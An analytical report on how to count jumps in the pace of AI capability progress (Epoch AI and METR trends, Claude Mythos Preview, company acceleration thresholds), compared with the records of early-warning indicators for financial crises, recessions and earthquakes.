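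## The AI record: which jumps and alarms can be counted

Measurements of real AI progress consistently show that it sped up in 2024. Some later readings could mark the start of another acceleration, but most are too recent to score. The number of jumps and alarms in the record depends on the measure, the threshold, and whether related gains count once or several times.

### The acceleration of 2024

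On real benchmark scores, the detection method of Ho and colleagues found a change in slope in April 2024. The capability of the best models rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards. They report a ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of two, so they recorded no acceleration. The printed slopes give 1.957, so an analyst who rounded to one decimal place and accepted a ratio of exactly two would have recorded one. A later slope about 2% higher would also have reached the threshold, and their 95% confidence interval for the slope over the whole period extends about 20% either side of the estimate.

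The same method reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so this bend would be weak evidence without support from other measures. METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. It suggested that this length had gone from doubling every seven months to doubling every four, which Ho and colleagues convert into a 1.75-fold speed-up. Using models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found a 40% speed-up on METR's measure, dated to October 2024. On its own capabilities index, it found a 90% speed-up, dated to April 2024.

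In April 2026, Epoch AI found that reasoning models had progressed roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Its update with data from September 1, 2026 gives trends of 14 index points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others, a ratio of 2.2 before rounding.

| Analysis | Measure | Date of change | New pace divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks on one scale | April 2024 | 1.95 |
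| Ho and colleagues, from METR's doubling times | Task length | 2024 | 1.75 |
| Epoch AI, models to December 2025 | Capabilities index | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, models to December 2025 | Task length | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Three of four measures | Arrival of reasoning models | 2 to 3 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 data | Capabilities index | September 2024 | 2.2 |

All six rows show faster progress, but only two would count as jumps under a twofold threshold. Five would count under a threshold of 1.5, though it would also produce more false positives on noisy data.

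The dates differ partly because capability both jumped and began to grow faster. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 points and its line for other models at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. If both lines are extended backward, they meet in early February 2024, so a method that fits a line which can bend but not jump would tend to date the change too early. This may be why two of the analyses found a bend in April, five months before the first reasoning models appeared.

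A six-month difference in the date of a jump can decide whether an indicator gets a hit. Suppose an alarm with a twelve-month window began in June 2024. A jump in October 2024 would count as a hit with four months' notice, but a jump in April 2024 would count as a miss because it came before the alarm.

The change was also hard to see at first. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the old trend ran from about 127 to 138 points in mid-September 2024, so o1-mini's score of 136.6 fell inside it. The first score outside the interval came in December, three months after the first reasoning models, when OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 and the upper limit was about 139. Epoch AI fitted the old trend to models released as late as February 2025, so an analyst at the time would have had less data and a wider interval.

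### How well the speed-up survived Epoch AI's checks

The April 2026 study is the most thorough test of whether this was a real change. Epoch AI used four metrics: its capabilities index, METR's task length, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, which is built on unusual machine-learning tasks. WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up. Across the other three metrics, the best of the eight curves Epoch AI compared was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

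Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts, adding one observation to the data each time and fitting them again. For the capabilities index, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways:

- only models that set a record when they came out
- the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- a daily series that rises steadily between records, so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress

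The main conclusions held for all four.

Epoch AI checked stability by removing single observations, or blocks of 10% of the daily series, and testing whether a different curve then predicted best. Any curve that predicted best in at least 5% of these trials was included in the set of best-performing curves. In a series of 20 observations or fewer, a curve can qualify by predicting best after a single removal. Several curves that steepen over time did nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI says it cannot give a precise growth rate. The study is therefore much better evidence that progress sped up than for any particular ratio, which is a problem for a rule that depends on whether the ratio exceeds two.

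The best-fitting curve also relies on hindsight, since nobody could have separated reasoning models from others before September 2024. And progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Epoch AI points out that the three metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, which AI companies had chosen to improve and where computers can easily check answers.

WeirdML V2 has too little early data to show whether a jump occurred. Epoch AI's first fit included scores up to January 2025, so every forecast in the test covered a period after the change. An analyst should record this metric as inconclusive rather than as a domain without a jump.

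### Claude Mythos Preview as an alarm

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that scored well above the company's earlier trend. Whether this counts as an alarm depends on the rule used to define one.

The three largest AI companies have different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anterola and colleagues compare the versions in force that spring. OpenAI's threshold is a full model generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress, with automation as a plausible cause. Google DeepMind's is a substantial but unquantified acceleration from historical rates.

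Luis Lafuerza, who led this part of the work, shows that the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds can require the same amount of extra progress. If r is the normal yearly progress, twice the normal pace for one year produces an extra

(2r − r) × 1 = r

and five times the normal pace for three months produces an extra

(5r − r) × 3/12 = r

Both amount to one additional year of ordinary progress. Anterola and colleagues propose the fivefold rate for at least three months as a common minimum, because reaching it takes a more advanced AI system, so every company should be able to accept it.

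They then tested Mythos Preview on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, where it scored 161. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 152 but had come out only 61 days earlier, too recently to satisfy a three-month rule, so they compared it with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos Preview. The gain was 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. They took the normal pace from the period between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the score rose 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the recent pace to the normal pace is 2.66. If the gain is measured from Opus 4.6 instead, the recent pace is 53.9 points a year and the ratio is 3.29.

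Both figures fall between the thresholds of two and five. They are imprecise because Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart, but even if each of the four scores behind the main estimate were off by one point, the ratio would stay between 2.07 and 3.43, within the same thresholds.

The equivalence between a twofold pace for a year and a fivefold pace for three months also fails at intermediate paces. A company that kept up 2.66 times its normal pace for a full year would gain 20 months of extra progress, far more than either threshold implies, without meeting the fivefold one. In the 134 days before Mythos Preview, Anthropic gained about seven months of extra progress.

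The normal pace has to come from a fixed period. If an analyst kept updating it, continuous acceleration would raise it too, and the ratio might never cross the threshold, however fast progress became.

### Whether AI caused the rise

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, discusses the cause of the acceleration and also measures it differently. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the record-setting models in its own series, placing the break at each of the last three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The ratio of the slopes ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. A rule that raises an alarm when the slope at least doubles would therefore have raised one for some break dates but not others.

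Anthropic used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also repeated the analysis as of each past release date to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend at release. A method that found a break every time would produce constant false alarms. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. Few were hard enough for Mythos Preview, so that model's score had large error bars.

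The company accepted that its progress had bent upward but concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. It gave four reasons:

- Staff interviews attributed the identifiable gains to human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time.
- The rise reflected work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it could not show what the model itself would contribute.
- Staff reported being about four times as productive with the model as without AI, but research also depends on computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as large a productivity gain.
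- Early reports of major independent discoveries by the model shrank when the company investigated them.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic says they are also the hardest for it to substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. The productivity figure may be too high. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the true gain was about 1.6 times, which Todd thinks would speed up AI progress by only about 1.2 times.

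Todd thinks it more likely that the result was a fluke or a company catching up, or that Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing power, which it could not keep increasing at that rate. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch AI's public index, while on Anthropic's version it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and other multi-step work, while Epoch AI's includes more tasks in advanced mathematics.

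For scoring an indicator, the requirement about cause creates a practical problem. The pace of progress is something outsiders can calculate, but they can't repeat confidential interviews. Anterola and colleagues also argue that faster progress may justify more safety measures whatever its cause, because defenses have less time to adapt. The same reading therefore has three possible entries in the record:

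| Rule | Alarm in April 2026? |
|---|---|
| Five times the normal pace for three months | No |
| Twice the normal pace, from any cause | Yes |
| Twice the normal pace, with AI as a plausible cause | No, by Anthropic's assessment |

Anthropic uses acceleration mainly to rule out danger, reasoning that if progress has not sped up, AI cannot be speeding it up. This is sensible in most circumstances but could fail if something else slowed progress at the same time. For example, if growth in computing power slowed while AI made research more efficient, the overall trend might not change.

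### A leap for one company

Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows why an analyst must decide in advance whether to count jumps for each company or only for the best models from any company. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model scores 53 on the testing firm's index. More than seven months earlier, Google's previous model above its smaller Flash class had scored 30. But Argon only equaled OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the best available capability did not jump. The size of Google's gain also depends on the baseline, since Argon scored only 12 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

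Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google attributed the model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment, and that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily.

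Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view in November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements can both be true, because AI may do much of the work behind each advance without progress getting faster, particularly if further gains are getting harder to find. The interview also provides no measured change in pace, so it doesn't justify counting Argon as a jump.

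If jumps were counted separately for each company, many would be cases of catching up, because a company that is behind can close the gap quickly by adopting existing methods. Of the 13 reasoning models that set records on Epoch AI's public index, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Anthropic's only record came in June 2026, so Todd's suggestion that the company had been catching up is plausible, though the data do not include Mythos Preview.

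### Which readings have settled

By September 2026, the 2024 acceleration had lasted long enough to count as a jump. The record-setting reasoning models tracked by Epoch AI followed a straight-line trend for 21 months, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

The same data show no clear second acceleration. Todd had suggested watching whether the next one or two major releases came in above trend. Both did, but by amounts well inside the prediction interval. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released sixteen days after the Mythos Preview assessment, scored 161.7 points, compared with 160.1 on the trend line, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, compared with 162.0.

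The formula from Anterola and colleagues also gives a ratio for Fable 5 on the public index, 1.4. Fable 5 came 124 days after Opus 4.6 and scored 7.5 points higher, a pace of 22.1 points a year, compared with 15.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio is lower than the 2.66 for Mythos Preview two months earlier, but the two indices use different benchmarks, which could explain part of the difference.

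The data also don't show that progress has leveled off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits the data with two S-shaped curves, one for base-model abilities and one for reasoning. On this account, growth in base-model abilities began to slow in November 2024, reasoning has produced most of the gains since, and capabilities will soon plateau unless there is another breakthrough. The paper's forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until July 2026 and then falls below it.

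The public index had no new record between June 9 and mid-August 2026, the latest release date in the data. By then the trend line was two points above the record, but the record was still within the 90% prediction interval. Two earlier gaps between records, of 96 and 104 days, were longer than this one. The data don't include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon.

| Event | Reading | Did a lasting acceleration follow? |
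|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 1.4 to 3 times the earlier pace | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 2.66 times on Anthropic's index | Open |
| METR's study of Anthropic, October 2026 | About twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 | Open |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | 23 points above its predecessor | Google found none |

An analyst can score METR's October estimate as a hit for the April alarm, with six months' notice, only after showing that METR measured a new acceleration and not the one that set off the alarm. With a twelve-month window, the alarm should not enter the false-alarm ratio until the window closes in April 2027.

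The 2024 change can also be treated as an alarm for a further acceleration. If the trigger is a doubling of pace and the alarm begins in December 2024, when o1 scored outside the old trend's range, the alarm was false, because progress continued in a straight line through 2025. But Ho and colleagues' ratio of 1.95 is below a doubling, so by their estimate there was no alarm. The completed record of this indicator therefore contains either one false alarm or no alarms. One false alarm out of one gives an exact 95% interval of 2.5% to 100% for the false-alarm ratio.

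### How many independent cases there are

The recent record of the best models contains one confirmed jump and one or two candidates. Older episodes, such as the 2012 success of the image-recognition network AlexNet, predate these indices. Counting the 2024 jump once for every benchmark where it appeared would inflate the number of jumps.

Some of the agreement among metrics comes from shared data. Ho and colleagues' scale and Epoch AI's mathematics index both use FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The metrics also score many of the same models, so one strong release can set a record on all of them. The number of benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to the amount of evidence. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight on their scale without adding any questions.

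A single benchmark can show a jump even when AI capability improved steadily. Scores follow an S-shaped curve, so they climb fastest when new models' abilities pass through the benchmark's range of difficulty. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites one-year gains of 49 percentage points on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, and 67 points on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Steady progress could produce gains like these on any benchmark of suitable difficulty.

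A formula from survey statistics converts related observations into an *effective number of cases*. Suppose n observations fall into groups of m, and any two observations in the same group have a correlation of r. If each has a variance of σ², the variance of their average is

σ²/n × (1 + (m − 1)r)

Independent observations would give σ²/n. The bracket is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance, so dividing by it gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

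effective number = n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

Take three jumps, each visible on six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.8. There are 18 observations in groups of six, and the formula gives 18/(1 + 5 × 0.8) = 3.6 cases. The result depends on the correlation:

| Correlation within a jump | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 3 |

More benchmarks would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number would make three jumps equivalent to at most 3/0.8 = 3.75 independent cases.

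Ignoring the correlation between benchmarks makes a hit rate look far more certain than it is. An indicator that caught two of the three jumps would score 12 out of 18 when counted by benchmark. Treating those 18 results as independent trials gives an exact 95% interval of 41% to 87%, while the interval for two out of three is 9% to 99%.

The value of 0.8 is an illustration, but it is in a realistic range for benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues tested how well 18 single benchmarks predicted METR's task lengths, and the median result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8. For a hit rate, however, the relevant correlation is between outcomes, meaning whether the indicator catches the jump on one benchmark when it catches it on another. If one alarm covers a single advance that reaches six benchmarks within the same few months, it will nearly always be a hit on all six or on none. The correlation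 is then close to 1, and the three jumps count as little more than three independent cases.

### When combining AI domains helps

There is a good case for combining domains. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles at broadly similar rates across nine domains. If domains develop in similar ways, an indicator that works in one is more likely to work in another, and combining them is less likely to mix unrelated patterns.

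Scores in separate domains also contain information that a single index misses. In *One Capability or Many?*, several underlying factors predicted held-out scores on economically relevant benchmarks better than one general index did when the prediction methods were linear. Those methods fitted best, but the general index did better with methods that used decision trees. Ho and colleagues also found some specialization. Claude models scored higher than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on a benchmark with images, where Gemini models scored higher than predicted.

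Extra benchmarks can make each jump easier to see even when they add no jumps. Measurement errors on different benchmarks may be much less correlated than the jumps. If the errors had a correlation of 0.2, six benchmarks would be equivalent to 6/(1 + 5 × 0.2) = 3 independent measurements, and the error in their average would be 42% smaller than the error on one benchmark. By the formula linking noise to detection time in the simulations, an acceleration would become visible about 30% sooner. The analyst would be able to date the jump more accurately and measure the lead time more reliably, but would still have only one case.

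Domains similar enough to combine can also have jumps that depend on each other. Nine domains may improve at similar rates because the same models, chips and training methods drive all of them. One new method will then move them together, as reasoning models did for programming and mathematics. Combining domains raises a test's power most when an indicator works similarly in each domain but the jumps have different causes.

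Suppose an analyst has five jumps in five domains, and alarms cover 30% of the record. If the jumps are independent, a worthless indicator will catch at least four of them only 3% of the time. Now suppose that three of the jumps came from one advance, so that the indicator catches all three or none. It then reaches four hits whenever it catches that advance and at least one of the other two jumps. For a worthless indicator, the probability is

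0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) = 15%

The analyst would believe the test had a 3% error rate when the real rate was five times as high. Counting the shared advance once leaves three cases, and the indicator must catch all three to pass. An indicator with a true hit rate of 80% passes 51% of the time, compared with 74% if all five jumps had been independent. Jumps in five domains therefore provide the additional power only if they have five separate causes.

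To judge whether jumps in two domains have separate causes, the analyst can ask whether one would probably have happened without the advance behind the other. Dates alone can't settle this, because one advance may reach different domains at different times, and two unrelated advances may arrive together. The 2024 gains in programming and mathematics fail this test because the same reasoning models produced both. A later jump on tasks whose answers are hard to check might pass if a new training method caused it, and a jump in robotics might pass if it came from better hardware or new data on physical movement. The analyst should record the suspected cause of each jump before looking at the indicator. Otherwise, it would be tempting to merge the jumps that the indicator missed and count each one it caught as separate.

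## Warning systems for financial crises, recessions and earthquakes

An indicator that tracks a doubling in the pace of AI progress has at most one completed alarm, too few to show how its score would change once people relied on it. Economists and seismologists, who have longer records, chose indicators using past crises, recessions and earthquakes, then kept tracking those indicators as new events occurred.

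### Three models before the Asian crises

In July 1997 a currency crisis began in Thailand, and others followed in Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) examined how well three earlier models would have helped an analyst in late 1996 predict these crises.

One of the three was the signals model of Kaminsky and colleagues, which has 15 indicators. In a later version, Kaminsky adds up the active signals, giving more weight to indicators with lower noise-to-signal ratios. The estimated probability of a crisis is how often a total that high was followed by one within 24 months.

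Berg and Pattillo set the thresholds on data from 23 countries between 1970 and April 1995, then applied the model to the next 20 months. They counted an alarm for every month in which a country's estimated probability was above 25%:

| | In sample, to April 1995 | Out of sample, May 1995 to December 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Country-months | 6,860 | 460 |
| Months with a crisis in the next 24 months | 1,229 (18%) | 122 (27%) |
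| Share of those months under alarm | 41% (501) | 25% (31) |
| Share of quiet months under alarm | 15% (841 of 5,631) | 15% (52 of 338) |
| Share of alarm months that were false | 63% | 63% |
| Pre-crisis share minus quiet share | 26 points | 10 points |

The model lost more than half its skill out of sample, according to the measure in the last row, which adjusts for how common crises were. The share of false alarms was the same in both periods, but crises were more common in the later one, so alarms placed at random would have been false only 73% of the time, compared with 82% in sample.

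A stricter cutoff of 50% gave only six alarms out of sample. Five were correct, but the model missed the other 117 pre-crisis months.

Berg and Pattillo conclude that the signals model beat guesswork, with a p-value of 0.014 at the 25% cutoff. That test treats the 460 months as independent, although they are 20 consecutive months from each of 23 countries. The 122 pre-crisis months could have come from as few as seven countries. If months from the same country had a correlation of 0.8, the 460 months would be equivalent to about 28 independent cases, and to even fewer because several of the crises belonged to one wave. The model may well have had some skill, but the p-value overstates the evidence for it.

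The model's readings for individual countries would have misled an analyst in 1996. It ranked the Philippines and Brazil as most at risk, with crisis probabilities above 30% all year, but neither had a crisis in 1997 by its definition. Thailand and Indonesia stayed below 17% and ranked 16th and 18th of the 23 countries, though Thailand then had the most severe crisis and Indonesia the third most severe. South Korea was above 30%, but only in the first half of the year. Across all 23 countries, the predicted ranking still explained 28% of the variation in the actual ranking.

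Brazil's currency did collapse in January 1999, but the 24-month window for the last reading of 1996 had closed the month before, so all of those alarms count as false.

The other two models did no better than guesswork. Frankel and Rose built theirs on annual data from more than 100 developing countries. Its definition of a crisis also used yearly figures, and the Asian currencies fell so late in 1997 that none of those countries met it that year.

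Sachs, Tornell and Velasco studied which countries suffered most after Mexico's crisis of December 1994. Their equation explained 69% of the variation among 20 countries, but it fitted seven coefficients to those 20 observations. When Berg and Pattillo used revised data and added three countries, the figure fell to 44%. The best of several versions of the equation explained only 5% of the variation in 1997.

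Tornell later changed the specification. When fitted only to the 1994–95 crises, the new version predicted the pattern of 1997 well. This was not a true out-of-sample test, because Tornell chose the specification after the Asian crises had happened. Berg and Pattillo report that the new version performed poorly when other researchers tried it on the crises of 1998.

### Rebuilding the signals model

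Warning systems may do worse in later use than in backtests partly because the backtests were fragile. Berg and Pattillo tried to reproduce the original signals results with the same countries and years, but could not match 14 of the 76 crisis dates. Of the 12 indicators that had originally beaten random signals, four did worse than random in the reproduction. The noise-to-signal ratio for share prices was 0.47 in the original and 1.81 in the reproduction. They suspect that the discrepancies came from revisions to the underlying statistics and differences in how each team cleaned the data.

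Edison, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had similar trouble. In the original study, 13 of 14 indicators signaled before at least half of the crises, but only seven did in Edison's reconstruction. Edison then expanded the model to 28 countries and added indicators. The model showed signs of vulnerability in the Asian economies months before July 1997, but it frequently missed crises or predicted ones that never came. Edison recommends the model as a diagnostic tool that can't replace close study of each country.

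One of the added indicators, growth in short-term foreign debt relative to a country's currency reserves, signaled before 11 of 12 crises. But Edison had this data for only nine of the 28 countries, and none from before 1986, so the exact 95% interval for its hit rate runs from 62% to nearly 100%. Export growth signaled before 72% of 89 crises, a lower hit rate but a much more precise estimate. Berg and Pattillo also note that most of the interest in short-term debt relative to reserves arose after the Asian crises, so economists looked at the ratio partly because of events that came after all 12 crises in Edison's count.

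### The models that the IMF watched

IMF staff began tracking several of these models in 1999. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports that one of the two models with the longest horizons did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The results for the other were inconclusive, and two private models with short horizons generally performed poorly.

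GAO's *International Financial Crises*, a 2003 report from the audit office of the US Congress, gives counts for the IMF's own two models. One was the signals model, and the other estimated the probability of a crisis within 24 months from five variables, including short-term debt relative to reserves. About 80% of their alarms were false. A crisis was a little more than twice as likely after an alarm (about 20%) as without one (about 9%).

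The IMF accepted many false alarms in exchange for missing fewer crises. It set the alarm thresholds low, at an estimated probability of 15% for the signals model and 23% for the other. When a well-calibrated model estimates a 20% probability, 80% of the alarms at that level will be false, so four false alarms in five doesn't by itself show that the models failed. Even with these low thresholds, the models missed Argentina's crisis in 2002, though they anticipated Turkey's reasonably well.

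The alternative to these models was expert judgment, which also had a poor record. GAO found that the IMF's published economic forecasts for 87 emerging economies between 1991 and 2001 predicted only 15 of 134 recessions. Before 14 major financial crises, average forecast growth was 4.4%, but output then shrank by an average of 5.7%. Credit rating agencies did little better in Asia. Berg and Pattillo found that Moody's did not warn about any of the crisis countries until February 1997, when it lowered its outlook for Thailand.

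Experts can also explain away warning signs. At an IMF forum in November 2001, Eduardo Borensztein gave South Korea as an example of a country whose reputation for success could lead analysts to overlook bad numbers. A mechanical model would have flagged those numbers regardless of the country's reputation.

### A bank's live record

Private firms also built models, and one of them disclosed its results. In the transcript of that forum (IMF, 2016), Peter Garber describes a Deutsche Bank model called the Alarm Clock. For each of 19 emerging economies, it estimated every month the probability that the currency would fall sharply during the next month. The bank chose the alarm threshold that would have earned the most in past trading, which was only about 2.1% for a fall of 10% or more.

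The model went live in January 2000. Over roughly 20 months it produced 369 forecasts and 48 alarms, and six currencies fell by 10% or more. Garber's remarks about the errors are confused. At one point Garber subtracts six from 48 to get 42 false alarms, as if the model had caught every fall. But the error rates on the slides, 67% for falls and 13% for quiet months, fit only one set of whole numbers:

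| | Fall of 10% or more | No such fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 2 | 46 | 48 |
| No alarm | 4 | 317 | 321 |
| Total | 6 | 363 | 369 |

By this reconstruction, the model caught two of the six large falls. Alarms covered 13% of the forecasts, so random alarms at the same rate would have caught at least two about 18% of the time. The exact 95% confidence interval for the hit rate is 4% to 78%. Because so few large falls occurred, nearly two years of live use in 19 countries had provided very little evidence about how well the model predicts them.

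Deutsche Bank was nevertheless satisfied with the model, because the trades it recommended had earned about as much as in the backtest. An 8% fall in a currency counts as a false alarm in the table, but someone who bet against the currency profits from it. The bank also re-estimated the model every six months, so the live record comes from a series of slightly different models.

At the same forum, Kristin Forbes compared the Alarm Clock with models from Goldman Sachs and Credit Suisse First Boston. She ranked the 16 countries that all three covered by each model's monthly predictions for January to October 2001. All three models put the same country among their four most vulnerable in only four cases, and they never agreed on any of the four least vulnerable. Random rankings would produce about five such matches over the ten months, split evenly between the two groups. The models therefore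 agreed no more often than chance, even though they used much of the same data.

All three also showed average risk falling between August and October 2001, although the attacks of September 11 had darkened the outlook for the world economy. Forbes attributed this to the models' target, a currency fall of 5% or more. Many of the currencies had already fallen that far, so another fall had become less likely. Forbes also objected that the target was out of date, so the models could accurately predict an event that no longer mattered much to policymakers. When governments fixed their exchange rates, a sudden fall usually meant a crisis, but most now let their currencies move, and a 5% fall could be a healthy adjustment.

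### Tests on the crisis of 2008

Bussière and Mulder's *In Defense of Early Warning Signals* (2010) applies their 1999 model, unchanged, to the global financial crisis in 21 emerging and new European Union economies. The model has three variables: the current account balance (roughly, exports minus imports), currency overvaluation, and short-term debt relative to reserves. Between September and December 2008, the strongest pressure fell on countries that had looked weak on these measures before the crisis. The model also produced some misses and false alarms.

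This is good evidence that the three variables were still informative nine years later. But the test measured how well the model predicted which countries would suffer once a global shock arrived, and the model could not have predicted when the shock would come. All 21 results also depend on that single shock.

A government that acts on a warning may prevent the crisis, and the warning then counts as a false alarm. But Bussière and Mulder argue that governments seldom trust a model enough to act on it. Interest in the model fades when several years pass without a crisis, false alarms reduce its credibility, and a government facing an election may put off painful measures even if it believes the warning. If they are right, prevented crises explain few of the false alarms in these records.

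Banking crises offer a more hopeful case. In a paper for Germany's central bank, Beutel (2018) reports that conventional statistical models using credit growth, asset-price booms and external imbalances would have predicted the 2007–08 crisis out of sample for many countries. Machine-learning models would need further improvement before they added much. But the paper appeared a decade after the crisis, when economists already knew that credit and house prices had mattered. Excluding the crisis from the fitting data doesn't remove that knowledge from the choice of variables.

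### The yield curve and the recession that did not come

Long-term government debt usually pays more interest than short-term debt. When short-term rates rise above long-term ones, economists say the yield curve has inverted. In the United States, a recession has usually followed. In 2018, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco counted nine recessions since 1955. An inversion preceded each one by six to 24 months, and the only false alarm came in the mid-1960s.

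With a 24-month window, ten alarms cover at most 20 of those 64 years, or 31%. Random alarms with that coverage would catch all nine recessions about once in 35,000 tries. Luck is a poor explanation for this record, even if we allow generously for the window and interest rates having been chosen after the fact.

The same record is much weaker evidence of how far to trust the next alarm. Nine of ten alarms were correct, which gives an exact 95% interval of 56% to nearly 100%. An indicator whose alarms were false one time in five would still have a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. Starting from a uniform prior, the chance that the next alarm would be false was 2/12, or 17%.

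The yield curve inverted again in 2019, and a recession began in February 2020. This counts as a hit under the usual scoring rule, but the cause was a pandemic, which bond traders could not have foreseen in 2019. Some economists argue that a recession was coming anyway, but nobody can check this. An analyst who excludes the episode because of its cause would have to examine the causes of the other nine recessions too, and might be tempted to do so only for doubtful hits. It is better to keep the hit and also report the result without it.

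In 2022 the curve inverted once more, and no recession followed in the usual window. The date on which this became a false alarm depends on the rule. These dates use the gap between ten-year and three-month rates, which turned negative in November 2022 and positive again in December 2024:

| Rule | Alarm expires |
|---|---|
| 12 months after the inversion began | November 2023 |
| 24 months after the inversion began | November 2024 |
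| 4 months after the inversion ended | April 2025 |
| 24 months after the inversion ended | December 2026 |

The San Francisco lead times run from the start of the inversion, so a test based on them ends in November 2024. Someone who renews the alarm each month the yield curve stays inverted could defend it for two more years.

As the original window ran out, some commentators argued that the real signal was the end of an inversion. The economics blog Econbrowser tested this on data since 1960. The signal fitted best with a lead of four months before a recession, but its pseudo-R² was still only 0.023, where zero means no information. It missed the recessions of 1960–61 and 1990–91, and it pointed to a recession in April 2025. A reader commented on the post that the end of an inversion adds little because every inversion eventually ends. It can help only with timing, and it has no value if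 the inversion was a false alarm.

The apparent accuracy of the earlier record also depends on which interest rates the analyst compares. Econbrowser notes that the gap between ten-year and two-year rates might have signaled the 1990–91 recession, which its own measure missed. Another reader lists both 1965–66 and 1998 as inversions with no recession. Adding 1998 to the San Francisco count would make nine of 11 alarms correct, with an interval of 48% to 98%.

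Many of the recessions in that count also came before the late 1980s, when economists began to promote the yield curve as a recession indicator. Since then it has given five alarms by the San Francisco measure, and again four out of five came before recessions, including the one in 2020. The interval for that share is 28% to 99.5%. If we treat the 2020 success as luck and count that alarm as false, the share is three out of five, with an interval of 15% to 95%. The record is too short for one false alarm, in 2022, to refute the indicator.

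### Five great earthquakes

Kossobokov and colleagues, whose claim of four earthquakes out of five came up earlier, tested two algorithms together. The first, M8, looks for unusual patterns in smaller earthquakes inside large overlapping circles and declares an alarm that lasts five years. The second, MSc, narrows the alarm to part of the circle. The researchers designed M8 using past earthquakes and published its rules before the test began, so they could not adjust it afterwards.

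M8 alone caught all five great earthquakes (magnitude 8 or more) between 1992 and 1997, and four remained after MSc had narrowed the alarms. They also reported results for a lower magnitude threshold. The p-values here come from the binomial formula:

| Target | Algorithm | Hits | Alarm fraction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 8 or more | M8 | 5 of 5 | 36% | 0.006 |
| Magnitude 8 or more | M8 with MSc | 4 of 5 | 18% | 0.004 |
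| Magnitude 7.5 or more | M8 | 10 of 19 | 40% | 0.19 |
| Magnitude 7.5 or more | M8 with MSc | 5 of 19 | 13% | 0.09 |

The alarm fraction here is the weighted share of space and time under alarm. The figures for great earthquakes agree with the reported significance of better than 1%, but they are fragile. If M8 had missed one of the five earthquakes, its p-value would have risen to 0.06. Its result would also fall short of the 1% level if the true alarm fraction were above 39.8%. The 36% figure depends on an estimate of where great earthquakes tend to happen, which researchers have to base mostly on smaller earthquakes because great ones are so rare. The calculation also assumes that earthquakes do not cluster in time, the assumption Luen and Stark objected to.

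At magnitude 7.5 and above there were almost four times as many earthquakes, and neither result was significant. M8 may work better for the largest earthquakes, which it was designed to predict, or its perfect score may have been partly luck. Five great earthquakes are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

The test continued after 1997. Molchan and a colleague later analyzed the record from 1985 to 2009, most of it from this test, which had published rules. They found evidence that M8 did better than a trivial rule, but even with 25 years of data, their estimates of its significance were still unstable because there had been so few great earthquakes.

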